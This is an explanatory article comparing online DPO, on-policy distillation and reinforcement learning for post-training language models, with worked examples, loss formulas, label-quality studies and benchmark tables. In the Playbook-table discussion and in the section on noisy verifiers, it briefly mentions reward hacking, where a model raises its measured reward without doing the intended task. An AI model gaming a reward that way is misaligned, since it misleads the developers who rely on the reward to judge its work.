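# Choosing among online DPO, on-policy distillation and reinforcement learning to post-train a language model

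## The three methods and the rule of thumb for choosing

Given any text, a large language model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Developers first pre-train the model to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of existing text. The resulting base model can continue almost any document, but it does not reliably answer questions. Post-training is all the training that comes afterwards, and it shapes how the model answers. Online DPO (direct preference optimization), on-policy distillation (OPD) and reinforcement learning (RL) are three post-training methods for a model that already follows instructions. All three train the model on its own answers.

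Language models usually learn to follow instructions through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good answers, written by people or a stronger model, and train the model to reproduce those answers token by token. Nearly every effective post-training pipeline starts with SFT, according to Hugging Face's guide *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025). Most base models are too unrefined to benefit from more advanced methods. But SFT teaches a model by imitation, and more of it brings diminishing returns. For example, a model may remain unable to repair its own faulty code because the examples contain no good repairs to copy.

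### Why imitation leaves a model unprepared for its own mistakes

Suppose a shirt costs 40 dollars, and a shop takes 25 per cent off and then adds 10 per cent tax. A good example answer calculates a discounted price of 30 dollars and a final price of 33. The fine-tuned model, working alone, might instead subtract 25 dollars and write that the discounted price is 15. The example answer doesn't include this mistake, so it doesn't show what to write next. The model will probably add the tax correctly and answer 16.50.

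Song and Zheng (2026) describe the same situation in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*. After the student takes a wrong intermediate step, a solution prepared in advance no longer fits the student's position. The AI company Thinking Machines calls the consequence compounding error. It explains in its October 2025 post *On-Policy Distillation* that after an early mistake that the source of the examples would never make, the model moves further and further from the text it trained on.

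A policy is the model seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt, and a rollout is one complete answer sampled from it. Training is on-policy when the rollouts come from the current version of the model, and off-policy when the text comes from a person, another model or an older version. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) organize their survey, *Large Language Model Post-Training*, around this distinction. Off-policy text can show a model behaviour it does not yet produce reliably, while on-policy training corrects the model in situations that its own outputs lead to. This is a good reason to run SFT before an on-policy method.

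A result from robotics-style imitation learning suggests how much the difference could matter. Suppose a learner departs from an expert at a small rate ε in situations the expert visits. Over a task of L steps, its accumulated error can grow in proportion to εL² in the worst case. If the expert also corrects the learner in situations the learner visits, the bound can fall to εL, so doubling the task's length doubles the worst case instead of quadrupling it. In *Lecture 7* of a 2026 course on post-training, Lambert treats this as more of an analogy for language models, whose training losses compare probability distributions rather than count right and wrong moves. The εL bound also assumes that the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes.

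There is direct evidence that a model's earlier errors make it more likely to err again. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that paired words with whole numbers and asked them to keep a running sum as new words arrived. They then rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose. Accuracy also dropped in long conversations with a flawless history, but the planted errors made it drop further. Larger models showed this effect too, but recent "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, did not. The experiment didn't compare training methods, so it doesn't show which one best addresses the problem.

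### One loop, three sources of feedback

Each of the three methods samples rollouts, gets feedback on them, adjusts the model and samples again. For the shirt problem, the model might write several solutions, some ending in 33 and some in 16.50.

In online DPO, a judge, which can be a person or a program, compares two of these solutions and marks one as better, which makes them a preference pair. In OPD, the model being trained is the student, and a second model, usually a stronger one, is the teacher. The teacher computes the probability it would have given each token in the student's solution, but generates no text itself. RL assigns a reward to the whole solution. The reward may come from a verifier, a program that here checks whether the last number is 33, or from a reward model, a separate model trained on preferences to score any answer. Reward models are used for tasks such as essays,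 where no program can check the result.

The methods also share some mathematics. A common form of RL seeks high reward without letting the model drift far from a reference model, a frozen copy of an earlier version, usually the one at the start of the run. The objective, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses throughout, is to maximise expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference:

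$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here x is the prompt, y an answer, r its reward, π the policy and π_ref the reference model. The KL divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another. In this direction, the reverse one, it is the average over the policy's own rollouts of the logarithm of π/π_ref. The number β sets the price of drifting. The objective has an exact solution:

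$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β), then divides by a constant Z so that the probabilities again add up to one. Lambert calls the result a "reward-tilted reference" in *Lecture 10* of the same course.

Some made-up numbers show the tilt. Let the shirt problem have only two possible answers. The reference model gives 33 a probability of 0.2 and 16.50 a probability of 0.8, and a verifier gives them rewards of 1 and 0. With β = 0.5 the correct answer gets a weight of 0.2 × exp(2) ≈ 1.48 and the wrong one keeps 0.8. After division by their sum, 2.28, the probabilities are 0.65 and 0.35. Other values of β move the balance:

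| β | Probability of 33 | Probability of 16.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | 0.9998 | 0.0002 |

The best policy at β = 0.5 still errs a third of the time because of the penalty for distance from the reference. A policy that always answered 33 would earn a reward of 1 but incur a penalty of 0.80, for a net of 0.20. The unchanged reference model also nets 0.20, and the optimum nets 0.41. The larger β is, the less the reward can move the model from its starting point. The Playbook's advice on preference optimization describes the opposite effect. Because the best policy is found by multiplying the reference's probabilities, an answer to which the reference gives zero probability stays at zero, whatever its reward.

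RL moves the policy towards such a target by sampling rollouts, then raising the probability of those that earn more than a baseline and lowering that of the rest. OPD takes the teacher's distribution as the target and moves the student towards it token by token. Online DPO inverts the formula, treating the ratio between policy and reference as an implicit reward, and adjusts the policy so that the preferred answer in each pair has the higher reward.

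*Learning beyond Teacher* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) showed that OPD is exactly the objective above with β fixed at 1 and the reward set to the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the reference model's. If the teacher gives the correct answer, 33, a probability of 0.9, the rewards are log(0.9/0.2) ≈ 1.50 for the correct answer and log(0.1/0.8) ≈ −2.08 for the wrong one. With these rewards, the formula gives 0.9 and 0.1, which are the teacher's probabilities. The reference model cancels out, so any model can serve as the reference.

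The key step in online DPO is to solve the formula for the reward. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (July 2026) states the general result that the log-ratio of policy to reference recovers the reward up to a scale and a constant for each prompt. In the worked example, the two log-ratios differ by 2.0, and multiplying by β = 0.5 gives the original reward gap of 1. The constant cancels when both answers are to the same prompt, so pairs of answers are enough. Original DPO could therefore replace the separate reward model and the RL step with a single loss, as *Lecture 6* of the course explains.

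Much current RL departs from this common target. Several 2026 recipes, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3, set β to zero, which makes any policy that always gives a top-scoring answer optimal. Lambert and colleagues tested a small penalty for a model that operates a computer terminal, found that it made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and left it out. Even without a penalty, sampling from the model itself appears to limit drift. Shenfeld and colleagues, whose work the lecture summarises, found that among the many policies that solve a new task, RL tends to settle on one near the starting model, and that how much a model forgets older skills closely tracks how far it has moved from its starting point. They traced RL's advantage over SFT to the on-policy data.

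### How much a rollout teaches

The methods differ sharply in how much the model learns from each rollout. Suppose the wrong shirt solution is 60 tokens long. A verifier returns one number for all 60, which shows that the solution failed but not whether the discount or the tax was at fault. A preference pair gives one comparison for two rollouts. A teacher returns 60 numbers, one for each token. According to Thinking Machines, RL teaches a fixed number of bits per rollout regardless of its length, while the amount distillation teaches grows with the number of tokens.

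The company tested how much this density helps. It used RL to train a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on mathematics, then used the result as the teacher for the original model, which hadn't had that training. Distillation reached the teacher's level in fewer than 10 update steps, while RL had taken 70. The comparison favors distillation in one respect, because RL first had to find the successful strategy that distillation then copied.

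More feedback is also not necessarily better, because a teacher's score measures agreement with the teacher. In the shirt solution, the teacher should penalise the token "15", where the reasoning goes wrong, but may not penalise "16.50", because that number follows from the earlier text. Thinking Machines saw this pattern in a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the teacher penalised the phrases that led the student astray but not the wrong final answer. A verifier detects the wrong result but doesn't identify the step that caused it. Song and Zheng add that even a capable teacher can give misleading guidance once the preceding text contains an error.

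### The Playbook's table

Hugging Face condensed the choice between the methods into a table in the Playbook, published on 30 October 2025. In paraphrase:

| Method | When to use it | Trade-offs | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | Preference labels are cheap; behaviour must keep pace with a changing model | Easy to repeat and steadier than RL; depends on the quality and coverage of labels; few training frameworks support it | Any size, where preferences capture more than imitation can |
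| On-policy distillation | A stronger teacher is available | Simple and cheap; the student inherits the teacher's biases and is limited by its ability; only two frameworks, TRL and NemoRL, support it | Most effective below 30 billion parameters |
| Reinforcement learning | Answers can be verified, or tasks need reasoning or planning in several steps | Flexible and powerful; costly, harder to stabilise and in need of careful reward design; most frameworks support it | Best from 20 billion parameters up |

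The Playbook has twelve authors, including Loubna Ben Allal and Lewis Tunstall, whom a CERN lecture notice describes as the leader of Hugging Face's post-training team. Their advice draws on projects such as SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model they trained on 11 trillion tokens with 384 high-end processors. They had earlier used DPO to build the chat model Zephyr and started Open-R1, an effort to reproduce the distillation pipeline of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They had less experience with RL, and released SmolLM3 without any, mostly for lack of time, and because preference training on a fixed dataset had already made it the best model of its size.

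The size column has the weakest support. The two head-to-head comparisons beside the table, OPD against RL and online DPO against RL, both used models of 8 billion parameters, so they can't show whether a boundary lies at 20 or 30 billion. The limit for distillation resembles the Qwen3 developers' decision to use full RL training for their two flagships, of 32 and 235 billion parameters, and distill the smaller models. But this is only one product line, and cost may explain the decision just as well as effectiveness.

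Hugging Face's own later experiment also casts doubt on the recommended minimum of 20 billion parameters for RL. The team applied GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm, to the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3, and its score on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, nearly doubled compared with the earlier preference training. However, the gain was in the mode in which the model answers without long reasoning, and it required a penalty on length. Attempts to train this mode and the long-reasoning mode together were unstable. RL may still work best for larger models, but this result shows that it can work for smaller ones.

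The columns can also conflict, and the table does not rank them. A team with a 3-billion-parameter model, a reliable verifier and no teacher should use RL according to one column and avoid it according to another. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. The table lists it only for RL, although online DPO may use the same reward model as its judge.

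*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes a pattern that spread among leading developers during 2026, after the table appeared. They train separate specialists, usually with SFT and then RL, and use OPD to merge the specialists' skills into one final model. RL produces the teachers for distillation, so these developers combine two methods that the table lists as alternatives. DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra each drew on more than ten such teachers. Not every recipe follows this pattern. GLM-5 was trained with three successive stages of RL after SFT, and Kimi K2.5 with SFT and then RL on text and images together.

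## Checking which labels can be had

Each row of the Playbook's table begins with cheap preference labels, a stronger teacher, or answers that a program can verify. A project rarely has all three kinds of feedback. The feedback it can get, and the errors in that feedback, may rule out a method before cost or model size matters.

### Preferences

People can compare two answers to almost any prompt, but Hugging Face describes human comparison as extremely expensive and hard to scale. Online DPO makes this harder because it needs fresh labels throughout training. A run of 150 steps with 64 prompts per step would need at least 9,600 comparisons, and each step would have to wait for its labels. This makes an automatic judge, either a general language model or a reward model, the practical choice.

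Automatic judges vary widely in accuracy. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) brings together 58 studies of errors in automatically computed rewards. In one study, 18 judges were given the harder half of a set of disputed grading criteria, and their balanced accuracy ranged from 56 to 85 per cent, where guessing would score 50. In another, training with judges that were at most 81 per cent accurate made the model worse, while training with judges that were at least 92 per cent accurate improved it. Judges also tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more helps less than it would if they were independent. Nine leading judges carried about as much information as two independent ones. A small budget for human labels may therefore be best spent on checking the judge on the model's own answers.

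The easiest pairs to make need no judge. A strong model and a weak one answer the same prompt, and the developers mark the strong model's answer as better without reading either. Hugging Face built more than 250,000 pairs for SmolLM3 this way, using Qwen3 models with 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. If both had answered the shirt problem, the larger model's answer would have been marked as better even if it ended in 16.50. Such errors should be rare when one model is much stronger than the other. The more serious limit is that neither answer comes from the policy, so the pairs suit ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset. For online DPO, a team would first have to train a reward model on the pairs, then use it to label new rollouts.

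A few thousand preference pairs may be enough. The SmolLM3 team varied the number from 2,000 to 340,000 and saw stable performance, except that scores in the long-reasoning mode fell somewhat beyond 100,000. The final run used 169,000 pairs, but smaller sets also improved on the SFT model. The test used a fixed dataset and a single 3-billion-parameter model, so it doesn't show how many labels online DPO needs.

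A team whose labels arrive slowly can also work in rounds. Snorkel AI divided a set of prompts into three parts. For each part, it sampled answers from its current model, had a grader rank them and trained on the resulting pairs. The labels then follow the policy as it changes, though less closely than in online DPO.

### Checkable answers

Verifiers can check answers to mathematics problems with a known final answer, programs with unit tests, and proofs in a formal language such as Lean. Some of these tasks already have labels. For example, the Big-Math dataset has more than 250,000 problems with verified answers.

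Even with a correct answer key, the checker can be wrong. For the shirt problem, a simple rule might accept "33" and reject "thirty-three dollars". Rules that compare final answers err mostly by rejecting correct ones. *TinyV* (2025) traces these false negatives mainly to differences in language, formatting and notation. Gupta and Joshi report that 38.5 per cent of the 226,000 rejected answers in its audit were correct. The problem grows when answers take more varied forms. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested three rule-based verifiers on a dataset with diverse answer formats. Almost everything they accepted was right, but they accepted only 35, 47 and 58 per cent of the correct answers.

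*Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes an easy way to find correct answers that a verifier rejects. The test rewrites the reference answer in an equivalent form and submits it to the verifier. Because the two answers are equivalent, any rejection is an error, and nobody has to judge it by hand.

When unit tests err, they more often accept wrong programs than reject correct ones, because they try only some inputs. Language models used as verifiers also tend to accept too many wrong answers. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, one such model accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong answers and rejected 16.2 per cent of correct ones. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4 per cent of correct ones.

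If errors strike at random, these two rates determine how much signal remains. Let ρ⁺ be the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts and ρ⁻ the share of correct answers that it rejects. A correct answer then earns an average reward of 1 − ρ⁻ and a wrong one earns ρ⁺. The difference between them is

$$J = 1-\rho^{+}-\rho^{-}$$

GRPO learns from the difference between each reward and the average of its group. J is 0.90 for the rule-based checker above and 0.50 for the model. In theory, learning slows as J falls, stops when J reaches zero and reverses when J is negative.

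Experiments fit this theory only in part. In one study, flipping the rewards for 40 per cent of the questions reduced J to 0.2, yet Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent on MATH-500. With clean rewards it reached 75.9 per cent. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30 per cent were flipped, even though J was higher, at 0.4. The kind of error matters too. In a study of code generation with J at 0.3, the final score was 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards.

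Wrong answer keys can do more damage than random flips. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) re-examined a dataset that earlier researchers had used to show that RL works even when every label is wrong, and found that at least 16 per cent of the labels were correct. When they removed these and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the rest, it scored 8.5 to 10 points lower than with clean labels, and no better than when they rewarded it only for putting its answer in the required format. Making 10 per cent of the labels wrong lowered the score by 1.5 points.

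They found that ordinary human mistakes did similar harm. They checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Across five base models, training on the uncorrected examples gave 5 to 12 per cent lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

Gupta and Joshi explain the difference between these results and the milder ones by where the errors come from. Zhu and Kang's wrong labels for mathematics were a model's own mistakes. If the answer key for the shirt problem gives 16.50, which the model already answers four times in five, RL reinforces that error, whereas random flips don't favor any particular mistake. Errors that a policy can learn to trigger are even more dangerous because they can lead to reward hacking. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

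Gupta and Joshi found that only rechecking the labels helped when reference answers were wrong. TinyV addresses a different fault, in which a rule-based checker rejects correct answers, and uses a small model to recheck everything the rule rejects. This raised scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6 per cent longer.

### A teacher and access to its probabilities

On-policy distillation works only if the training program can read the teacher's probability for each token the student writes. Thinking Machines points out that any instruction-tuned model with public weights can serve as the teacher. *SODA* (2026) notes that outsiders can get only generated text from proprietary models such as GPT-5 or Claude.

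The teacher and student usually also need the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. If the student writes "16.50" as one token but the teacher's tokenizer splits it into "16", "." and "50", the teacher has three probabilities where the student has one. The two models' lists of possible next tokens also differ.

Hugging Face's *Unlocking On-Policy Distillation for Any Model Family* (2025) introduced GOLD, a method for distilling from a teacher whose tokenizer differs from the student's. GOLD groups the student's and teacher's tokens so that matching groups cover the same text, then multiplies the probabilities within each group. If the teacher splits a number into three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8, the whole number gets 0.36. GOLD then compares the two models directly on tokens that appear in both vocabularies. For the remaining tokens, it sorts each model's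 probabilities and compares them by rank.

Results were worse when the vocabularies had less in common. The team used Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, with a teacher that scored 0.71:

| Student | Vocabulary overlap with teacher | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | nearly 100% | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 64% | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 6% | 0.02 | 0.03 |

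The students also differ in family and size, so overlap may not explain the whole pattern. In June 2026 Hugging Face replaced GOLD's alignment step. The old step could fail for an entire text when only the student's tokenizer added a start marker, as happens with Llama-3 students and Qwen3 teachers, so the Llama score may understate what GOLD can do.

In *Bridged Self-Distillation for On-Policy Learning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried another cross-tokenizer method on four Qwen3 students. Average scores on competition mathematics changed by −0.8 to +3.4 points. A teacher that shares the student's tokenizer remains the safer choice when a suitable one is available.

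When the teacher provides only text, the simplest option is SFT on its answers, but that gives up on-policy training. According to *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), an on-policy substitute must extract guidance from the teacher's text and use it to evaluate what the current student writes. The paper's method has the teacher help derive a list of criteria for each prompt, then rewards the student's rollouts for meeting them.

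Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, instead trained a second model, the discriminator, to tell the teacher's answers from the student's. The student earns a higher reward when the discriminator scores its answer as more like the teacher's, and both models keep learning. With GPT-5-Chat as the teacher, a 14-billion-parameter student improved from 50.0 to 52.1 on a chat test graded by another model, slightly above the teacher's 51.7. But the student started only 1.7 points behind the teacher, so this test could show little transfer of ability. Both methods give one reward for the whole answer and train with RL, so they lose the token-by-token feedback that makes OPD efficient.

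Chen and colleagues recover some of that detail. The outside teacher writes a solution to each problem in advance. Given this solution, a frozen copy of the student scores the student's rollouts token by token, while a verifier determines whether each rollout should be reinforced. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the teacher, four students gained 1.7 to 4.2 points, compared with 0.5 to 1.4 for the criteria-based method. SFT on the same short answers lowered the scores of three of the four. The benchmarks contained only 90 problems in total, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The method also requires a verifier, which a project with only a teacher may lack.

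A team may have technical access to a model without having permission to train on its answers. Commercial providers have often barred customers from using outputs to build competing models, so a team should read the current terms before collecting training data from one.

### How far a few prompts stretch

OPD can reuse a prompt many times, because the teacher scores each new attempt. Thinking Machines repeated its 8-billion-parameter distillation experiment with a single, randomly chosen maths prompt. Training ran for 20 steps of 256 attempts each, 5,120 in total, and the student roughly matched its teacher on the competition problems of AIME 2024. The company says that RL on a repeated prompt often leads a model to memorise the final answer, whereas OPD trains it to approximate the teacher's whole distribution.

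These conditions were favorable because the teacher was the same base model after RL, so the student mainly had to learn a way of reasoning close to what it could already do. Distillation may take many more prompts if the teacher comes from another model family or the task requires new knowledge.

RL can also work with very few problems, but this depends heavily on the model. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran GRPO on eight mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 29.7 points on MATH-500 before its training reward levelled off at step 302. Llama-3.2-3B gained 10.8 points before its reward levelled off at step 55, and Llama models needed at least 512 problems to generalise well. The difference appears to come from earlier training. SFT on written-out reasoning, especially after further pre-training on mathematics, let a small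 Llama model learn from scarce or noisy labels too.

Even the Qwen model needed more than eight labels. The researchers chose the problems from a larger pool, keeping only those that the model solved in some but not all of 16 attempts, and this required an answer key for the pool. A team with few labels might also train a teacher on them and then distill from it.

### When the model is its own teacher

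A team with worked solutions but no stronger model can try self-distillation. The teacher is a frozen copy of the model that is given the problem and its solution, while the student is given only the problem. The teacher scores the student's rollouts as in ordinary on-policy distillation, and their tokenizers match because both are the same model.

Self-distillation can make models that reason at length less accurate. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) tested it on five such models in competition mathematics, and all five got worse. Qwen3-1.7B had the largest drop in average accuracy, from 37.2 to 30.8 per cent. Ordinary OPD from an 8-billion-parameter teacher raised the same model to 39.2. When that teacher also saw the solution, the student fell to 35.0, so the harm came from the extra information rather than from distillation itself.

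The damage appeared mainly when the models were allowed long answers. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per answer, the self-taught models matched or beat the originals. With a limit of 32,000 tokens or more, they matched the originals or did worse, and their answers were much shorter. Kaur and colleagues suggest that a teacher that already has the solution gives low probability to words such as "wait" and "maybe", which models use when they start to reconsider. The trained students used these words less often, though this doesn't prove that their absence caused the errors. Showing the teacher only the final answer did less harm.

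The gains from self-distillation may not come from showing the teacher the solution. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, compared teachers that saw the solution with teachers that saw only the problem. The largest improvements came when the teacher used its long-reasoning mode and the student did not. In that setting, teachers without the solution produced better students, by 15.2 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 8.6 points for an 8-billion-parameter model. A 1.7-billion-parameter model showed no clear difference.

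The teachers could use a worked solution to solve problems, and having one raised the 4-billion-parameter teacher's accuracy on hard problems from 1 to 64 per cent. But when shown partial answers that contained an error, the teachers recognised only 13 to 26 per cent as wrong, depending on the teacher's size. A worked solution may therefore be more useful as an answer key for RL than as an aid to a teacher.

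If only prompts are available, RL can reward the model for agreeing with its own most common answer. For the shirt problem, that would reinforce 16.50. Gupta and Joshi report that this approach can help on small sets of problems. On full training datasets, however, they report that every self-generated reward in one study led to collapse within roughly 1,000 steps. In another study, labelling 20 per cent of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers selected those problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

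| Available label | Methods it permits |
|---|---|
| A judge or reward model that can assess new rollouts | Online DPO; RL |
| Fixed "strong versus weak" pairs | Ordinary DPO; online DPO or RL after training a reward model on the pairs |
| A verifier with a reliable answer key or tests | RL; online DPO on pairs of passing and failing rollouts |
| An open-weight teacher with the same tokenizer | OPD |
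| An open-weight teacher with another tokenizer | OPD through GOLD or a similar method, with less certain results |
| A teacher that provides only text, where its terms allow training | SFT; RL with a discriminator or a list of criteria; bridged self-distillation if there is also a verifier |
| Worked solutions without a teacher | RL if a program can check the final answers; self-distillation, with caution for models that reason at length |
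| Prompts alone | Self-distillation from the long-reasoning mode to the short one; brief RL on majority answers |

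## Running online DPO

A team with a judge or verifier for new rollouts can run online DPO. Each update uses the same loss as ordinary DPO. The only difference is that the pairs come from the current policy, so they change as the policy changes.

### From reward to loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the loss from the objective that DPO shares with RL. Taking logarithms of the formula for its best policy and solving for the reward gives

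$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The constant Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which makes it very expensive even to estimate. The Bradley-Terry model removes the need for it. This standard model of paired comparisons assumes that the probability of preferring answer y⁺ to answer y⁻ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

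$$P(y^{+}\succ y^{-}\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y^{+})-r(x,y^{-})\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50 per cent, a difference of 1 gives 73 per cent and a difference of 2 gives 88 per cent. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels. DPO then adjusts the policy π to make the judge's actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimising

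$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{+}\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{-}\mid x)}\right)$$

In the shirt problem, the reference model gives the correct answer, 33, a probability of 0.2 and the wrong answer, 16.50, a probability of 0.8. At the start the policy equals the reference, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69. If a few updates change the policy's probabilities to 0.4 and 0.6, the log-ratios become log(0.4/0.2) ≈ 0.69 and log(0.6/0.8) ≈ −0.29, a gap of 0.98. With β = 0.5, the implied probability that a judge would prefer 33 is σ(0.49) ≈ 0.62, and the loss falls to −log 0.62 ≈ 0.48.

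Each update raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The size of the update depends on the probability that the policy assigns to the wrong order, which was 0.5 at the start and is now 0.38. A pair therefore has less effect as the policy learns to rank it correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

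### What β does

Suppose a judge prefers 33 in 73 per cent of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1. The average loss is then lowest when β times the gap in log-ratios equals 1. At β = 0.5 the gap is 2 and the policy gives 33 a probability of 0.65. At β = 0.1 the gap is 10 and the probability is 0.9998. The shared objective gave the same values earlier. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference, and Thinking Machines' documentation page *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* calls higher values more conservative.

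Because a verifier prefers 33 every time, no finite gap minimises the loss. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang et al., 2025) shows that DPO in effect treats the preferred answer as infinitely better. The policy can keep widening the gap for as long as training continues, and β determines how soon the pressure to widen it fades. That pressure falls to a fifth of its starting strength at a gap of 4.4 when β = 0.5, but only at a gap of 22 when β = 0.1.

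A higher β keeps the model closer to the reference, but Hugging Face describes it the other way round, which affects how to read its experiment. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 with APO-zero, a variant of DPO, at β values from 0.01 to 0.99. A β of 0.1 worked best, and lower values left the model worse than before preference training. Hugging Face concluded that matching the preferences matters more than staying close to the reference. But a low β leaves the model freer to drift, so the damage more likely came from drifting too far. A team whose model is losing older skills should raise β.

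### The training loop

Online DPO repeats five steps:

1. Sample two or more answers to each prompt from the policy.
2. Score them with a judge, reward model or verifier.
3. Take the best answer as preferred and the worst as rejected.
4. Update the policy on these pairs with the DPO loss.
5. After every s updates, copy the new weights to the model that generates the answers.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the loop with a reward model and new answers at every step, so s = 1. The method goes back to *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (2024), in which Guo, Zhang and colleagues sampled two answers and asked a larger language model to choose between them. Such judges can favor whichever answer comes first, so the researchers asked in both orders and averaged the scores. The update treats the answers and labels as fixed data, so unlike some RL algorithms,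 it doesn't need a separate model to estimate future reward.

The researchers tested the method on PaLM 2-XS, the smallest of the study's three Google PaLM 2 models, and used the largest as the judge. On a summarization task, ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset improved quickly but deteriorated sharply after about 3,500 steps, while online DPO kept improving. Human raters preferred the online model's summary in 64 per cent of comparisons and the offline model's in 8 per cent. The online model also wrote longer answers, which raters often favor, but it still scored higher when the answers were the same length.

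Much of the gain from online DPO depended on the judge. With the largest judge, online DPO won 82 per cent of automatically graded comparisons with offline DPO, which had learned from human labels. It won 47 per cent with a mid-sized judge and 36 per cent with a judge the size of the policy. Human raters were more favourable to that last model and scored it about level with offline DPO, but fresh answers still didn't make up for the weak judge.

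The raters also preferred online DPO to RL, choosing it in 58 per cent of four-way comparisons against 6 per cent for RL from human feedback. However, this was not a fair test of the algorithms because the RL runs used feedback from a frozen reward model, while online DPO used feedback directly from the large judge. When Guo and colleagues gave online DPO the reward model from their AI-feedback RL run, it still beat that run, but it won fewer than 30 per cent of comparisons with the version that used the large judge.

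### How fresh the answers must be

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta ran such a test in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025). They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and with GRPO, using the same verifier for mathematics and the same reward model for chat. They also varied s from 1, where the policy's latest version generates every answer, to ∞, where the starting model generates them all, which is offline DPO. They call the values in between semi-online.

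For mathematics, they drew on about 260,000 problems and paired a random correct answer with a random wrong one. For chat, they used 1,000 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT and paired the answers with the highest and lowest scores. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are chat tests in which a language model compares answers. In the scores below, GPT-4 judged the first and GPT-4o the second:

| Training | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
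|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO (s = ∞) | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO (s = 100) | 58.9 | 39.3 | unstable | unstable |
| Semi-online DPO (s = 10) | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO (s = 5) | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO (s = 1) | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

In mathematics, every method that refreshed its answers beat offline DPO, and these methods differed little from one another. The standard errors on MATH-500 were 1.1 to 1.6 points, so the scores don't reliably rank online DPO, GRPO and DPO with s = 100. At s = 100, one version of the model answers 6,400 prompts before its next refresh. It can generate these answers in parallel while training continues, which should save time when generation is slow.

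Chat training tolerated less delay and became unstable at s = 100. With 1,000 prompts in batches of 32, a full pass through the data takes about 32 updates, so s = 100 meant more than three passes without a refresh. The results for chat were also less even. Online DPO scored 8 points above GRPO on AlpacaEval and 4 below it on Arena-Hard, and it led in three of the four combinations of test and judge. The two methods were roughly equal overall, but a team could still see a sizeable difference on its own task.

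Hugging Face cites the study by Lanchantin and colleagues as evidence that DPO can match GRPO with far less compute. The researchers report no measured compute savings, though they give a reason to expect some, since each DPO update trains on two answers instead of a whole group. They also compared the methods on only one model, which has 8 billion parameters.

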